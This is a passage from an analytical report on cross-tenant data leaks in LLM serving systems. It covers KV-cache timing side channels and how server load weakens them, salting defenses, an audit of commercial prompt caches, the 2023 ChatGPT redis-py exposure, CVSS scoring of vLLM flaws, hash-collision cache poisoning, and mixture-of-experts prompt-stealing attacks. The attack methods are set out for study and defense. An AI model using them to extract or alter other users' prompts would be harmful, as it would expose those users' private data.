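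Addagada tested the proposed defense, KVGov, only in simulation, with every cache hit set to 5 milliseconds and every miss to 50. The simulated attacks always succeeded without KVGov and never with it. Addagada acknowledges that both results follow from the way the simulation works, and bases the security claim on the cryptography instead.

### What other traffic does to the signal

Researchers ran most of the early attacks on servers whose traffic they controlled. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured the signal on a vLLM server while real users were using it. The server ran an eight-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia GB10. Abu Bakar timed pairs of requests for a single token of output, the first before the test prefix was in the cache and the second after. Background programs called workers sent additional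 requests.

The main measure is Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the individual times:

```
d = (average uncached time − average cached time) / pooled standard deviation
```

If d is 1, the averages lie one standard deviation apart. At 0 there is no difference, and a negative value means that cached requests were slower. Abu Bakar made 12 runs at each of four levels of load:

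| Background workers | Mean d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the loss came with the first two workers, and the later steps are too small to distinguish from chance. The cache still saved the same computation, but queueing times probably varied more, which made the saving harder to detect. If the times for cached and uncached requests followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.78 would mean that a cached request is faster than an uncached one 71 times in 100, and a d of 0.21 would mean 56 times in 100.

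A further experiment with 120 runs measured that probability directly, as AUROC (the AUC of the vLLM advisory), and varied how much of each test request overlapped with added traffic. AUROC was 0.650 without added traffic, fell to 0.531 when traffic covered about 61 percent of the time, and rose to 0.574 when traffic was almost continuous. Abu Bakar suspects that intermittent traffic lowers AUROC most because it often slows only one request of a pair, while constant traffic slows both. The data fit this explanation, since d correlated more strongly with variation in the number of simultaneous requests (−0.42) than with the share of time covered (−0.11). However, Abu Bakar did not observe the scheduler itself.

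These experiments tested one load level after another, so changes in real traffic during the day could have affected the results. When Abu Bakar alternated between no, intermittent and constant added traffic, the load levels ranked in the same order, with the weakest signal under intermittent traffic. The baseline still varied a lot between experiments. Without added workers, mean d was 1.13 in the first pilot and about 0.30 in the 120-run experiment. So part of the reported difficulty depends on when somebody ran the test.

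The drop also appeared when vLLM ran one model across two GPUs in separate machines. Mean d fell from 3.42 to 0.51 with four workers (p < 0.01). Two pilots with SGLang were inconclusive. In both, d rose slightly under load, from 0.07 to 0.19 on one GPU and from 0.36 to 0.47 on two, but neither rise was statistically significant. SGLang shared its hardware with the live vLLM service during these pilots, so there was no baseline free of other load.

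Load can also defeat an attack by pushing the victim's text out of the cache. According to Abu Bakar, PromptPeek recovered shorter pieces of prompts once there were more than about 200 simultaneous users. That many users generated little traffic, because Wu's group had each simulated user send 40 requests every three hours, which is fewer than one request per second for all 200 together.

Abu Bakar still warns against treating a busy server as a defense, because the traffic may disappear at night and an attacker can combine several attempts. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine pairs is right 90 percent of the time without added traffic, 70 percent under constant traffic and 56 percent in the worst case. This assumes nine independent attempts, which requires the victim's text to return to the cache each time. That is realistic for a system prompt, but less so for a single question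 from a patient.

### Two findings, one Attack Complexity

A CVSS v3.1 base score gives attack complexity a single value, either Low or High. With a long match, Addagada's single request fits Low on a quiet server but High under the intermittent traffic that Abu Bakar measured.

The attacker's goal changes the damage as well as the difficulty, which moves the score in another direction. The following scores use FIRST's formula and assume an attacker with an ordinary account, no user interaction and Scope Unchanged.

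| Attack | Attack Complexity | Confidentiality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm one value on a quiet server | Low | Low | 4.3 |
| Confirm one value under heavy or irregular traffic | High | Low | 3.1 |
| Recover an unknown field whose disclosure does serious damage | High | High | 5.3 |

Even within the third row, attacks require very different amounts of work. An attack could be rated High whether it needs 60 requests or 500,000, because the amount of effort does not affect the rating. A blind search through 10^83 candidates should not get a score, because no analyst could be confident that it would succeed.

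For a service with regular quiet hours, Low attack complexity is the better choice for confirming a guess, since the attacker can wait for those hours, and High is better for recovering unknown text. An operator can use the environmental metrics to adjust the value for one installation, but these also allow only one value, and the load may change within the hour.

### What isolation removes and what it costs

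vLLM's patch for CVE-2025-46570 added the option of a separate salt for each tenant. If every cache applies the salt, it prevents all these attacks on prefix caches, including PromptPeek. In KVGov, the provider computes each salt from the tenant's identity and a secret key, which adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. The larger drawback is that tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached prefixes.

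Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown from giving each user a separate cache. The time to first token rose by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for one with 70 billion. In a test with long conversations, it rose by 50 percent on a large Qwen model and by 118 percent on DeepSeek-R1. The slowdown depends heavily on the kind of traffic. In three sets of prompts, they found that between 9 and 63 percent of the cached text could be reused across users.

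Addagada proposes boundary salting to keep some of this reuse. The engine leaves the common instructions unsalted and adds the salt at block k, the first one that contains private text:

```
h(k) = H(salt, h(k−1), tokens of block k)
```

Later fingerprints inherit the salt through the chain. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93 percent of the benefit of full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the share of the benefit kept drops to 63 percent. Both estimates are extrapolations from the A100 timings. Current engines do not offer the setting.

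Addagada argues that salting the shared part would not reduce what an attacker can learn. That is true of patient names and account numbers, which come after the boundary, but not of the system prompts that Song's group stole. If a developer's confidential instructions are in the unsalted part, another tenant can still probe for them. Someone also has to place the boundary correctly for every application.

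SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, decides whether to share each block separately. Every new block starts private to the user who created it. In the background, SafeKV looks for patterns such as phone numbers, then uses a small language model to check for less obvious personal information, and sends doubtful cases to the main model. Blocks that pass these checks are shared with all users. Compared with full isolation, SafeKV cut the extra time to first token in the conversation test from 50 to 12 percent on the Qwen model and from 118 to 34 percent on DeepSeek-R1. It also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second.

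In more than 94 percent of the test periods, on average, the attacker could not reliably tell hits from misses, but the attack still worked in some periods. The protection also depends on how the checks classify text. They mainly look for personal information, so they could release a law firm's confidential contract clause if it contains no names or numbers.

SafeKV also monitors how many different users reuse each block and makes suspicious blocks private again. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two conflicting ways, once as an unusually high ratio of users to hits and once as an unusually low one. Either way, the monitor responds only after a hit. If the checks have wrongly made a block with a patient's name shareable, an attacker who needs only one request to confirm the name can do so before the monitor responds.

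## Shared caches in commercial services and the missing CVE records

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked servers they ran themselves. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services as ordinary customers. They examined 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

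### Auditing a cache from outside

Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of cache sharing. With a per-user cache, a request can match only prompts that the same user sent earlier. Everyone under one company's account shares a per-organization cache, and every customer of the service shares a global cache. To test for a global cache, the researchers used a victim account and an attacker account in different organizations.

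The victim's account sent a prompt between one and 25 times. The prompt was 5,000 random letters, each a separate token. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to first token. For comparison, they timed fresh random prompts, which no cache could already hold. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so that a change in traffic would affect both alike.

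If the service has no shared cache at the tested level, the two sets of times follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

```
D = max over t of [ share of possible hits answered within t
                    − share of misses answered within t ]
```

If 70 percent of the possible hits but only 20 percent of the misses came back within 300 milliseconds, D is at least 0.5. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the service had no shared cache.

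The researchers set the significance threshold at 10⁻⁸, far stricter than the usual 0.05. They divided it by three because they tried up to three numbers of victim requests, and by two again where they could time responses in two ways. With 250 timings on each side, a gap of about 28 percentage points is enough to meet the threshold. Across all 22 models and four stages of testing, the chance of even one false detection is below one in a million.

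A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek documented a cache and reported the number of cached tokens with each answer, yet the test found no difference in its response times. The other services where the test detected no cache could also have had one.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 0.80 |
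| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 0.78 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | Global | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organization | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organization | 0.79 |

Average precision measures how well an attacker could pick out cache hits from single response times. Guessing would give about 0.5 here, and perfect separation gives 1. At a typical value of 0.8, the fastest responses were almost certainly hits, but many hits looked like misses, some probably because the request had reached a server without the cached copy. The OpenAI and Azure embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, showed caching only after 25 victim requests, perhaps because each provider spread requests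 over several servers.

Replicate's perfect score comes from times measured on the server. More than half of the services sent customers such times, often in undocumented response headers. An attacker who uses these times doesn't have to contend with network delays.

### What an attacker could do with it

The audit shows that customers shared caches, but not that anyone could read a stranger's prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts token by token and failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Detection also fell toward chance as prompts or matches got shorter. They considered the extraction attack by Song's group unlikely to threaten real services at the time, though they expected prompts built from known templates with private fields to be easier targets.

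When OpenAI's embedding model responded unusually fast, the embedding also differed slightly from the usual one, by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored the cache at lower numerical precision. With a global cache, one customer's request could therefore have slightly changed the result another customer received.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The paper's account of the disclosure includes no CVE identifiers, but vLLM received one for the same kind of leak a few months later.

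### Cache boundaries in 2026

Jaiswal (2024) wrote in *Prompt Caching 101*, a guide on OpenAI's developer site, that only members of the same organization could share a cache. OpenAI's current caching guide likewise describes routing within an organization and a processing region. Developers can also attach a key to each request, and requests with different keys do not share cache entries.

For Claude, the boundary depends on where the customer buys access. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party study aid, lists these levels:

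| Platform | Cache boundary |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Workspace, a subdivision of an organization |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Workspace |
| Microsoft Foundry | Workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Organization |
| Google's Vertex AI | Organization |

An organization here is whoever holds the account. Suppose the company behind the summarizing tool serves both the clinic and the law firm through one OpenAI account. OpenAI treats them as a single organization, so the boundary between organizations does not separate them. To isolate them, the tool's maker has to give each a separate key. OpenAI recommends this as a defense against "cache-hit probing" but does not require it, so the isolation, like vLLM's salt, is off until someone turns it on.

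OpenAI's interface also reports how many tokens came from the cache. If the tool passes that number on, an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. But GPT-5.6 and later models match cached text only at set points, usually the end of a message, and only after at least 1,024 tokens. With the default settings, an attacker would have to guess a whole message, which is much harder than guessing a 16-token block.

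The attacker's time window also varies. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, entries last five minutes, or an hour at a higher price, and each use renews that period. Entries from OpenAI's newer models can be reused for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays for it.

### The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023

A shared cache can also expose another customer's data directly. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, then found that the fault had also exposed payment details.

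ChatGPT cached user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached Redis through redis-py, an open-source library that keeps a pool of reusable connections. A server would send a request over a connection, collect the reply and return the connection to the pool.

If a request was canceled after the server had sent it but before the server collected the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. If the canceled request concerned the clinic's account and the law firm's request used the connection next, the law firm's request would receive the clinic's data. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error, but if the type matched, the server accepted the reply as valid.

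At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused many more request cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related information for 1.2 percent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Some subscribers received confirmation emails meant for others, which showed the card type and last four digits of the card number. Others who opened their subscription page could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date, along with the same card details.

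OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else, but it did not publish a number and could not rule out earlier cases. It patched the library, added checks that data from Redis belonged to the user requesting it, searched its logs and notified affected users.

The incident is a borderline case of a multi-tenant inference artifact. The conversation titles came from shared state around a running model, but the billing page had little to do with the model, and the same fault could have occurred in an online shop.

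### A score of 3.7

NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) covers the library flaw. NIST's vector there matches GitHub's for the vLLM flaw, except that the attacker needs no privileges and no other user has to take part:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.22                      = 1.41
Base score     = Roundup(2.22 + 1.41)             = 3.7
```

Red Hat rated both Attack Complexity and Privileges Required as Low, which gives a score of 4.3, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023). NIST's rating of High for Attack Complexity is easier to defend because the leak depends on a cancellation at a specific moment.

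A Confidentiality rating of Low fits ChatGPT reasonably well, since recipients could not choose whose data they saw and no full card numbers leaked. But other services also use redis-py, and one might keep medical notes in Redis. Rating Confidentiality High for that service would raise the score to 5.9. NIST also rated Availability None, although the fault most often caused a request to fail. Rating Availability Low, with Confidentiality still Low, would make the score 4.8.

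These scores rate the flaw in redis-py, not the incident at ChatGPT. The record lists versions of redis-py as the affected products, and the score would be the same if OpenAI had stored only harmless data in Redis. The description originally included the words "as used in ChatGPT and other products". Four days after publication, MITRE replaced them with a note that reports about ChatGPT had prompted the record, and referred readers to a second record, CVE-2023-28859, for data leaks across such connections in general.

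Under the current rules, ChatGPT still wouldn't get a separate identifier for this flaw, because the vulnerable code is in the shared library. The CVE Program asks suppliers to cite the library's identifier in their own advisories.

### How a hosted flaw gets a record

For years, most flaws in hosted services did not appear on the CVE list. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a 2019 rule allowed an identifier for a cloud flaw if customers or peers had to act to resolve it. Microsoft took the same approach in a 2022 dispute with the security company Tenable, which had reported flaws in its Azure cloud. It replied that it had fixed the problems and that customers did not need to do anything, according to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*.

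The CVE Program now recommends disclosing a flaw and assigning it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier or numbering authority needs to act or assess a risk. A clinic that has to work out whether patient data leaked is assessing a risk, so a cache leak could qualify even if nobody considers the harm significant. Numbering authorities are also not allowed to refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud or AI service.

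Under more detailed guidance added to the rules in August 2026, authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes undocumented or surprising security behavior, but they may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. An undisclosed global cache meets the condition for a vulnerability. In 2024, Gu and colleagues similarly did not count the organization-level caches at OpenAI and Anthropic as vulnerabilities, because both companies had documented them. A provider can therefore keep a default from being classed as a vulnerability by documenting it clearly, but this helps customers only if they read the documentation and can choose another setting.

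A CVE record must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product exists only as a fully hosted service. The record must not have the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. A search for this tag will therefore miss flaws such as those in vLLM and redis-py, even though those flaws can expose users of hosted services.

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud followed later that year and that Amazon Web Services was already issuing CVEs for its cloud products.

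Google has gone further in practice. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for June and July 2026 include three cross-tenant flaws that Google had already fixed for everyone:

| Record | What one customer could do to another | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-14934 | Take over a code repository in BigQuery, Dataform or Colab Enterprise | Critical |
| CVE-2026-12715 | Download source code from Firebase Studio | High |
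| CVE-2026-8934 | See request logs from App Engine | High |

Several bulletins with Medium or Low ratings have no CVE identifier, including one from June about a flaw that could send a customer's logs to an attacker's storage. Flaws with high ratings can also lack an identifier. BeyondMachines' *ImageRunner* (2025) describes a Google Cloud flaw that Tenable called critical and reported without an identifier or a score.

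A flaw in a global cache that only lets customers confirm guesses would score 3.1 or 4.3 under the reading applied to vLLM earlier. A provider that publishes only critical flaws would not publish this one, even if the cache covered every customer. If the provider also discovered the flaw itself, nobody else may know enough to request a CVE record.

### When there is no version to check

A CVE record for installed software lists the affected versions so that administrators know which ones to replace. A hosted service has no version that customers can see, so the CVE rules also accept dates. Google Cloud describes CVE-2026-93327, a flaw in its Application Integration service, as affecting versions before September 11, 2026, the day of the fix.

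The exposure ended on that date. To judge whether its own prompts were at risk, the clinic would also need to know when the exposure began, which models and regions it affected, and who shared the cache. Only the provider has this information. OpenAI's account of the 2023 incident was more useful for this than the CVE record because OpenAI gave the hours of the exposure and told subscribers which actions could have revealed someone's data.

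The score also depends on the provider's settings. An outsider can test the public interface but can't see how the service assigns requests to servers, how long cache entries remain, or whether the cache boundary has changed since the last test. Repeating the audit costs only $1.69 to $8.44 for a test with 25 victim requests per timing measurement. The audit can detect a prefix cache that is shared on the day of the test, but it would not detect a fault like the one in redis-py, which appeared only when requests happened to be canceled.

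CVSS v3.1 also handles a completed fix poorly. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Microsoft gave eight cloud flaws in May 2026 the same temporal values: unproven attack code, an official fix and a confirmed report. With FIRST's weights, these multiply the base score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, so a flaw with a base score of 10.0 still has a temporal score of 8.7. A small reduction makes sense for software that many people haven't yet updated, but 8.7 is a poor measure of the remaining danger in a service whose provider has fixed every server.

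### Are such records worth publishing?

The main objection to publishing CVE records for these flaws is that customers have nothing to install. A security team that already sorts through thousands of records would have to read more of them, only to learn that the provider has fixed the problem. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers would not want to spend time on these records. It added a column to its update guide and a field in its data feed so that those customers could filter the records out.

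The filter addresses most of that objection, but not the complaint that a CVE record is a poor format for a hosted flaw because it gives a date instead of a software version and a score that ignores how many customers were exposed. A detailed incident report can be better, but providers can publish one in any form or not at all, and customers have to know where to look. The security company Wiz has tried to address this with its own database of cloud flaws, which had nearly 200 entries going back to 2008, according to Kovacs.

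Customers may need to act even when there is no patch to install. Google Cloud said users didn't need to do anything to mitigate the Firebase Studio flaw, then suggested that those who had stored API keys there might replace them. A leaked prompt can't be replaced like a key, but the clinic may need to inform patients or stop sending their names to the service. CVE records also let customers compare how often different providers' tenant boundaries have failed, although a provider that discloses more will look worse than one that stays silent.

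The case for publication is strongest when a flaw may have exposed data before the fix, because the customer then has to make a decision that the provider can't make for it. For a shared cache, a useful record would state when the exposure began and ended, which models were affected and how widely the cache was shared. The existing CVE format can hold all of this in its dates and prose description.

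## When one tenant's request changes or receives another's output

CVE-2026-73558, which GitHub published on August 13, 2026, is a flaw in vLLM that can mix up tenants' data inside the model's own computation, whereas the redis-py fault did so in a store next to the model. According to the CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026), a request could receive "a partial or complete copy" of another user's result if vLLM processed the two requests in the same batch. The record lists every version before 0.27.0 as affected and scores the flaw 5.3 (Medium).

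### A number too large for 32 bits

The error is in `act_and_mul_kernel`, a small GPU program that vLLM runs in each layer of many models. For every token, it reads a row of 2d numbers, applies a function to the first half, multiplies the result by the second half and writes d numbers. The value of d depends on the model. The rows of all the requests in a batch lie one after another in memory, so the program has to calculate where each token's row starts:

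```
start = blockIdx.x * 2 * d
```

Here `blockIdx.x` is the token's position in the batch, counting from zero. The program calculated the start as a 32-bit number. When the true value was too large for 32 bits, the count began again from zero, and the program read a row near the beginning of the batch. That row could belong to another tenant.

The batch size at which this happens depends on whether the number is signed, meaning that it can be negative. In May 2026, dparikh79, in *[Bug] Fix integer overflow in activation_kernels.cu pointer arithmetic*, proposed a fix and put the limit at about 2.15 billion, the largest signed 32-bit number. But the same proposal gives the type of `blockIdx.x` as unsigned. In C++, multiplying an unsigned number by a signed one of the same size gives an unsigned result, which wraps only at 2^32, or about 4.29 billion. For the reported model, d is 14,336:

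```
Row length           = 2 × 14,336             = 28,672
Tokens before wrap   = 4,294,967,296 / 28,672 ≈ 149,796.6
First misread token  = position 149,797
Where it reads from  = 149,797 × 28,672 − 4,294,967,296 = 12,288
```

A batch therefore needs at least 149,798 tokens. The failing case a user reported to vLLM contained 19 sequences of 7,890 tokens, or 149,910 in total, so the index wrapped only for the last 113 tokens. Those tokens all belong to the last sequence, and they read numbers from the first sequence. This fits the summary in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, in which the last request in a batch receives the first user's result. With a signed index, the errors would have started halfway through the batch.

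The last user might not get a readable copy. With this model, position 12,288 is in the middle of a row, so the first user's numbers are out of place and may only garble the last user's answer. If d were 16,384, the count would wrap exactly at the start of a row. The CVE record does not describe what any recipient saw.

Few chat services would run a batch this large. vLLM splits long prompts into chunks to stay within a token limit that the operator can set. An answer on vLLM's forum, *It seems that vLLM stops due to prefill*, recommends a limit of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens to keep responses quick, and the flaw needs at least 18 times as many. An operator might allow such batches on a server that processes many long documents at once. The reported model, e5-v, does that kind of work, turning text and images into embeddings.

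The bug was public for almost three months before the CVE record appeared. dparikh79 described the results as "silently incorrect" but did not mention that they could contain another user's data. The proposed fix converts the index to a 64-bit number before multiplying. vLLM's maintainers did not merge it, but version 0.27.0 contains a fix. dparikh79 also found the same kind of multiplication in other GPU programs in vLLM but left those for separate patches.

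### Working out the 5.3

GitHub's vector describes an attack over the network with High complexity, which needs no privileges but does need another user to take part. Scope is Unchanged, and the only harm is a High loss of confidentiality. With FIRST's weights, this gives:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.56                      = 3.60
Base score     = Roundup(1.62 + 3.60)             = 5.3
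```

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national response team, lists the same two parts, rounded to 1.6 and 3.6.

User Interaction None is again a better value than Required, which presumably refers to the victim's request having to be in the batch. The victim's and attacker's requests must run together, unlike in the timing leak, where the attacker can arrive after the victim has left, but the clinic is still only using the service as intended. Attack Complexity High already covers this timing requirement, along with the need for a huge batch and the right position in it.

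The value None for Privileges Required is also doubtful. In its vector for the timing leak, GitHub assumes an attacker with an ordinary account, and the attacker here uses the same engine in the same way. None suits a server that accepts requests without a key, but a paid service should be scored Low. If both doubtful values change, the score stays at 5.3 because the changes cancel out.

Scope is again Unchanged under FIRST's rules, because the GPU program reads only its own engine's memory. The record's title calls the flaw a "Cross-User Data Leak", but the vector does not show that data went from one customer to another. The record's weakness type, from a standard catalog of programming errors, is integer overflow, so a search by type would not reveal the leak between customers either.

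The Confidentiality rating affects the score most. The recipient cannot choose what arrives and gets whatever is at the front of the batch. Recipients had no choice in the redis-py leak either, and NIST rated it Low. High is justified if the output could be a clinic's summary of a patient's record, because disclosing that does direct, serious damage. That is a reasonable worst case for a general-purpose engine, provided the copy is readable.

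| Changes to the official vector | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | Medium |
| PR:L, UI:N | 5.3 | Medium |
| UI:N | 5.9 | Medium |
| PR:L, UI:N, C:L | 3.1 | Low |
| PR:L, UI:N, S:C | 6.3 | Medium |

Integrity None is harder to justify, because an attacker could send the first request in a batch and spoil the answer to the last one. If the law firm's request is last, the firm receives a wrong answer along with the clinic's data. An analyst who treats the law firm as the attacker can ignore the wrong answer, because attackers do not count as victims of their own attack. Changing Integrity to Low in the second row of the table raises that row's score to 5.9.

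### A changed answer with the same 2.6

An earlier vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-25183, affects only integrity. The CVE Program's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) describes how one tenant could make another's request reuse keys and values from a different text.

vLLM's prefix cache identifies text by its fingerprints, which versions before 0.7.2 computed with Python's built-in `hash()` function. Any such function occasionally gives two different texts the same fingerprint, which is called a collision. Python's function is designed for fast lookups and doesn't prevent people from constructing collisions. The first block has no previous fingerprint, so vLLM used Python's empty value, `None`, instead. From Python 3.12 on, the hash of `None` is a predictable constant, so an attacker can work out a server's fingerprints in advance.

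Suppose the law firm knows the instructions that the clinic's tool sends. It finds a different opening block with the same fingerprint and sends that block first, followed by the rest of the instructions. Because the fingerprints are chained, those of the later blocks match the clinic's too. When the clinic's request arrives, the engine reuses the stored keys and values, and the model answers as though the clinic had begun with the law firm's text. The clinic gets no error message, and its logs show the correct prompt.

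GitHub's vector is the one for the timing leak with two values exchanged, C:N and I:L instead of C:L and I:N. The impact formula gives the three kinds of harm equal weights:

```
Timing leak:     ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)    × (1 − 0) = 0.22
Hash collision:  ISS = 1 − (1 − 0)    × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.22
```

Both flaws therefore score 2.6, although the timing leak confirms a guess about a patient and the collision flaw may change what the clinic reads about a patient. The score alone does not show this difference. Version 0.7.2 fixed the collision flaw, but the timing leak needs a separate salt for each tenant.

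User Interaction Required has the same weakness here, and changing it to None gives 3.1. Integrity Low is reasonable if the attacker can find only meaningless colliding text and cannot predict its effect. An attacker who could find colliding text that reverses an instruction would justify High, raising the score to 5.3. The CVE record contains no report of such an attack.

Other flaws in vLLM cause similar mix-ups without a difficult search for collisions. Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 46722* describes a cache that fingerprinted an image's pixels but not its shape, so a 30-by-100-pixel image could match a 100-by-30 one. GitLab lists a 2026 flaw in a vLLM feature that ranks documents by how well they fit a query. vLLM stored each query under an identifier that the sender could choose, so an attacker who reused a victim's identifier at the right moment could make vLLM score the victim's documents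 against the attacker's query.

### When experts have limited room

All of these are programming mistakes. One tenant's request can also change another's output because of the way a model divides up its work. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, so that no expert has too much to do:

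```
capacity = round( k × C × tokens in the batch / number of experts )
```

Here k is the number of experts per token, and C sets how much spare capacity the operator allows. When an expert is full, the layer skips the remaining tokens or sends them to another expert. A tenant's tokens can therefore be skipped or rerouted because of what other tenants have sent.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes such an attack on Mixtral. The victim's prompt asked for 1+1, and the model's most likely answer was "2", at 25.9 percent. The attacker supplied the other seven prompts in the batch, changed their tokens at random, and kept the changes that helped. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert and pushed out the victim's only token there, and the most likely answer became "1".

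The attack worked when the capacity limit let each expert take 20 or 40 percent of the batch's tokens, and failed at 50 percent or more. Mixtral normally has no such limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. In what they call a "toy experimental setting", they also assumed that the attacker fills the rest of the batch, always puts the victim last, and sees the probabilities the model assigns to the victim's answer. The attack failed when the victim came first.

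Later that year, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could use experts' limited capacity to read a victim's prompt. The attack targets expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it ranks highest from the whole batch. The attacker sends the known part of the victim's prompt, followed by a guess at the next token, and fills an expert with other text until one place remains. A correct guess gets the same rank as the victim's token, so their order in the batch decides which gets the place. The attacker runs the batch in both orders. If the expert accepts the attacker's token in one order and rejects it in the other, the guess was right.

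Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full, with about 100 queries to the target per token. The messages were single common English words, spelled out one letter at a time, so each token had only 27 possible values. They used the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router and rounded its numbers to create ties. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over everyone's position in the batch and a victim whose message appeared repeatedly in the batch. Checking one guess could also require trying every combination of experts on the attacker's own copy, which means 65,536 (2^16) combinations for two layers with eight experts each and 2^256 for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues describe the attack as infeasible against real systems.

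Current serving systems appear even further from these conditions. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide describes a mode in which the rest of the batch has no effect on an answer, and lists DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, both mixture-of-experts models, among those tested. Other tenants' tokens could affect an answer if they could fill an expert, so vLLM probably runs these models without a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, at least in this mode. Schedulers also add and remove requests between steps, which makes it hard to keep a victim's request in a chosen position in the batch. A provider with its own engine could still set such a limit, and customers would have no direct way to check.

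Neither attack has an obvious CVSS score, because both research teams had to alter the model before their attacks worked. A provider that does limit how many tokens each expert accepts can make such attacks harder by shuffling each batch or raising the limit. Hayes and colleagues found that either measure stopped their attack.

### Answers that vary with the load

In models without experts, the number of other requests can affect a user's output. Yona and colleagues write that in these models it is "essentially impossible" for one user's data to affect another user's output, which is true of the words in a request. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum can change the total. With three-digit precision, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

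GPUs split long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces an example in which the batch size determines how many pieces the attention step uses. A different split changes the result only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from there.

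Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect in 2025. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, the researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, running on vLLM. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most likely token and should have given the same answer every time, but they got 80 different answers. When they switched to GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

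LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a repeated prompt can get different answers because the server batches it with other users' requests. Researchers quoted by Willison (2025) also concluded that the main reason for the variation is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a GPU finish.

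Engines can prevent this, but they run more slowly. In one test described in an OpenAI forum thread, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the fixed-order programs. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that pads each batch to a constant size while the model produces its answers. vLLM's own mode is still in beta, and operators have to turn it on. vLLM recommends it for debugging, training and consistent behavior, and does not mention security.

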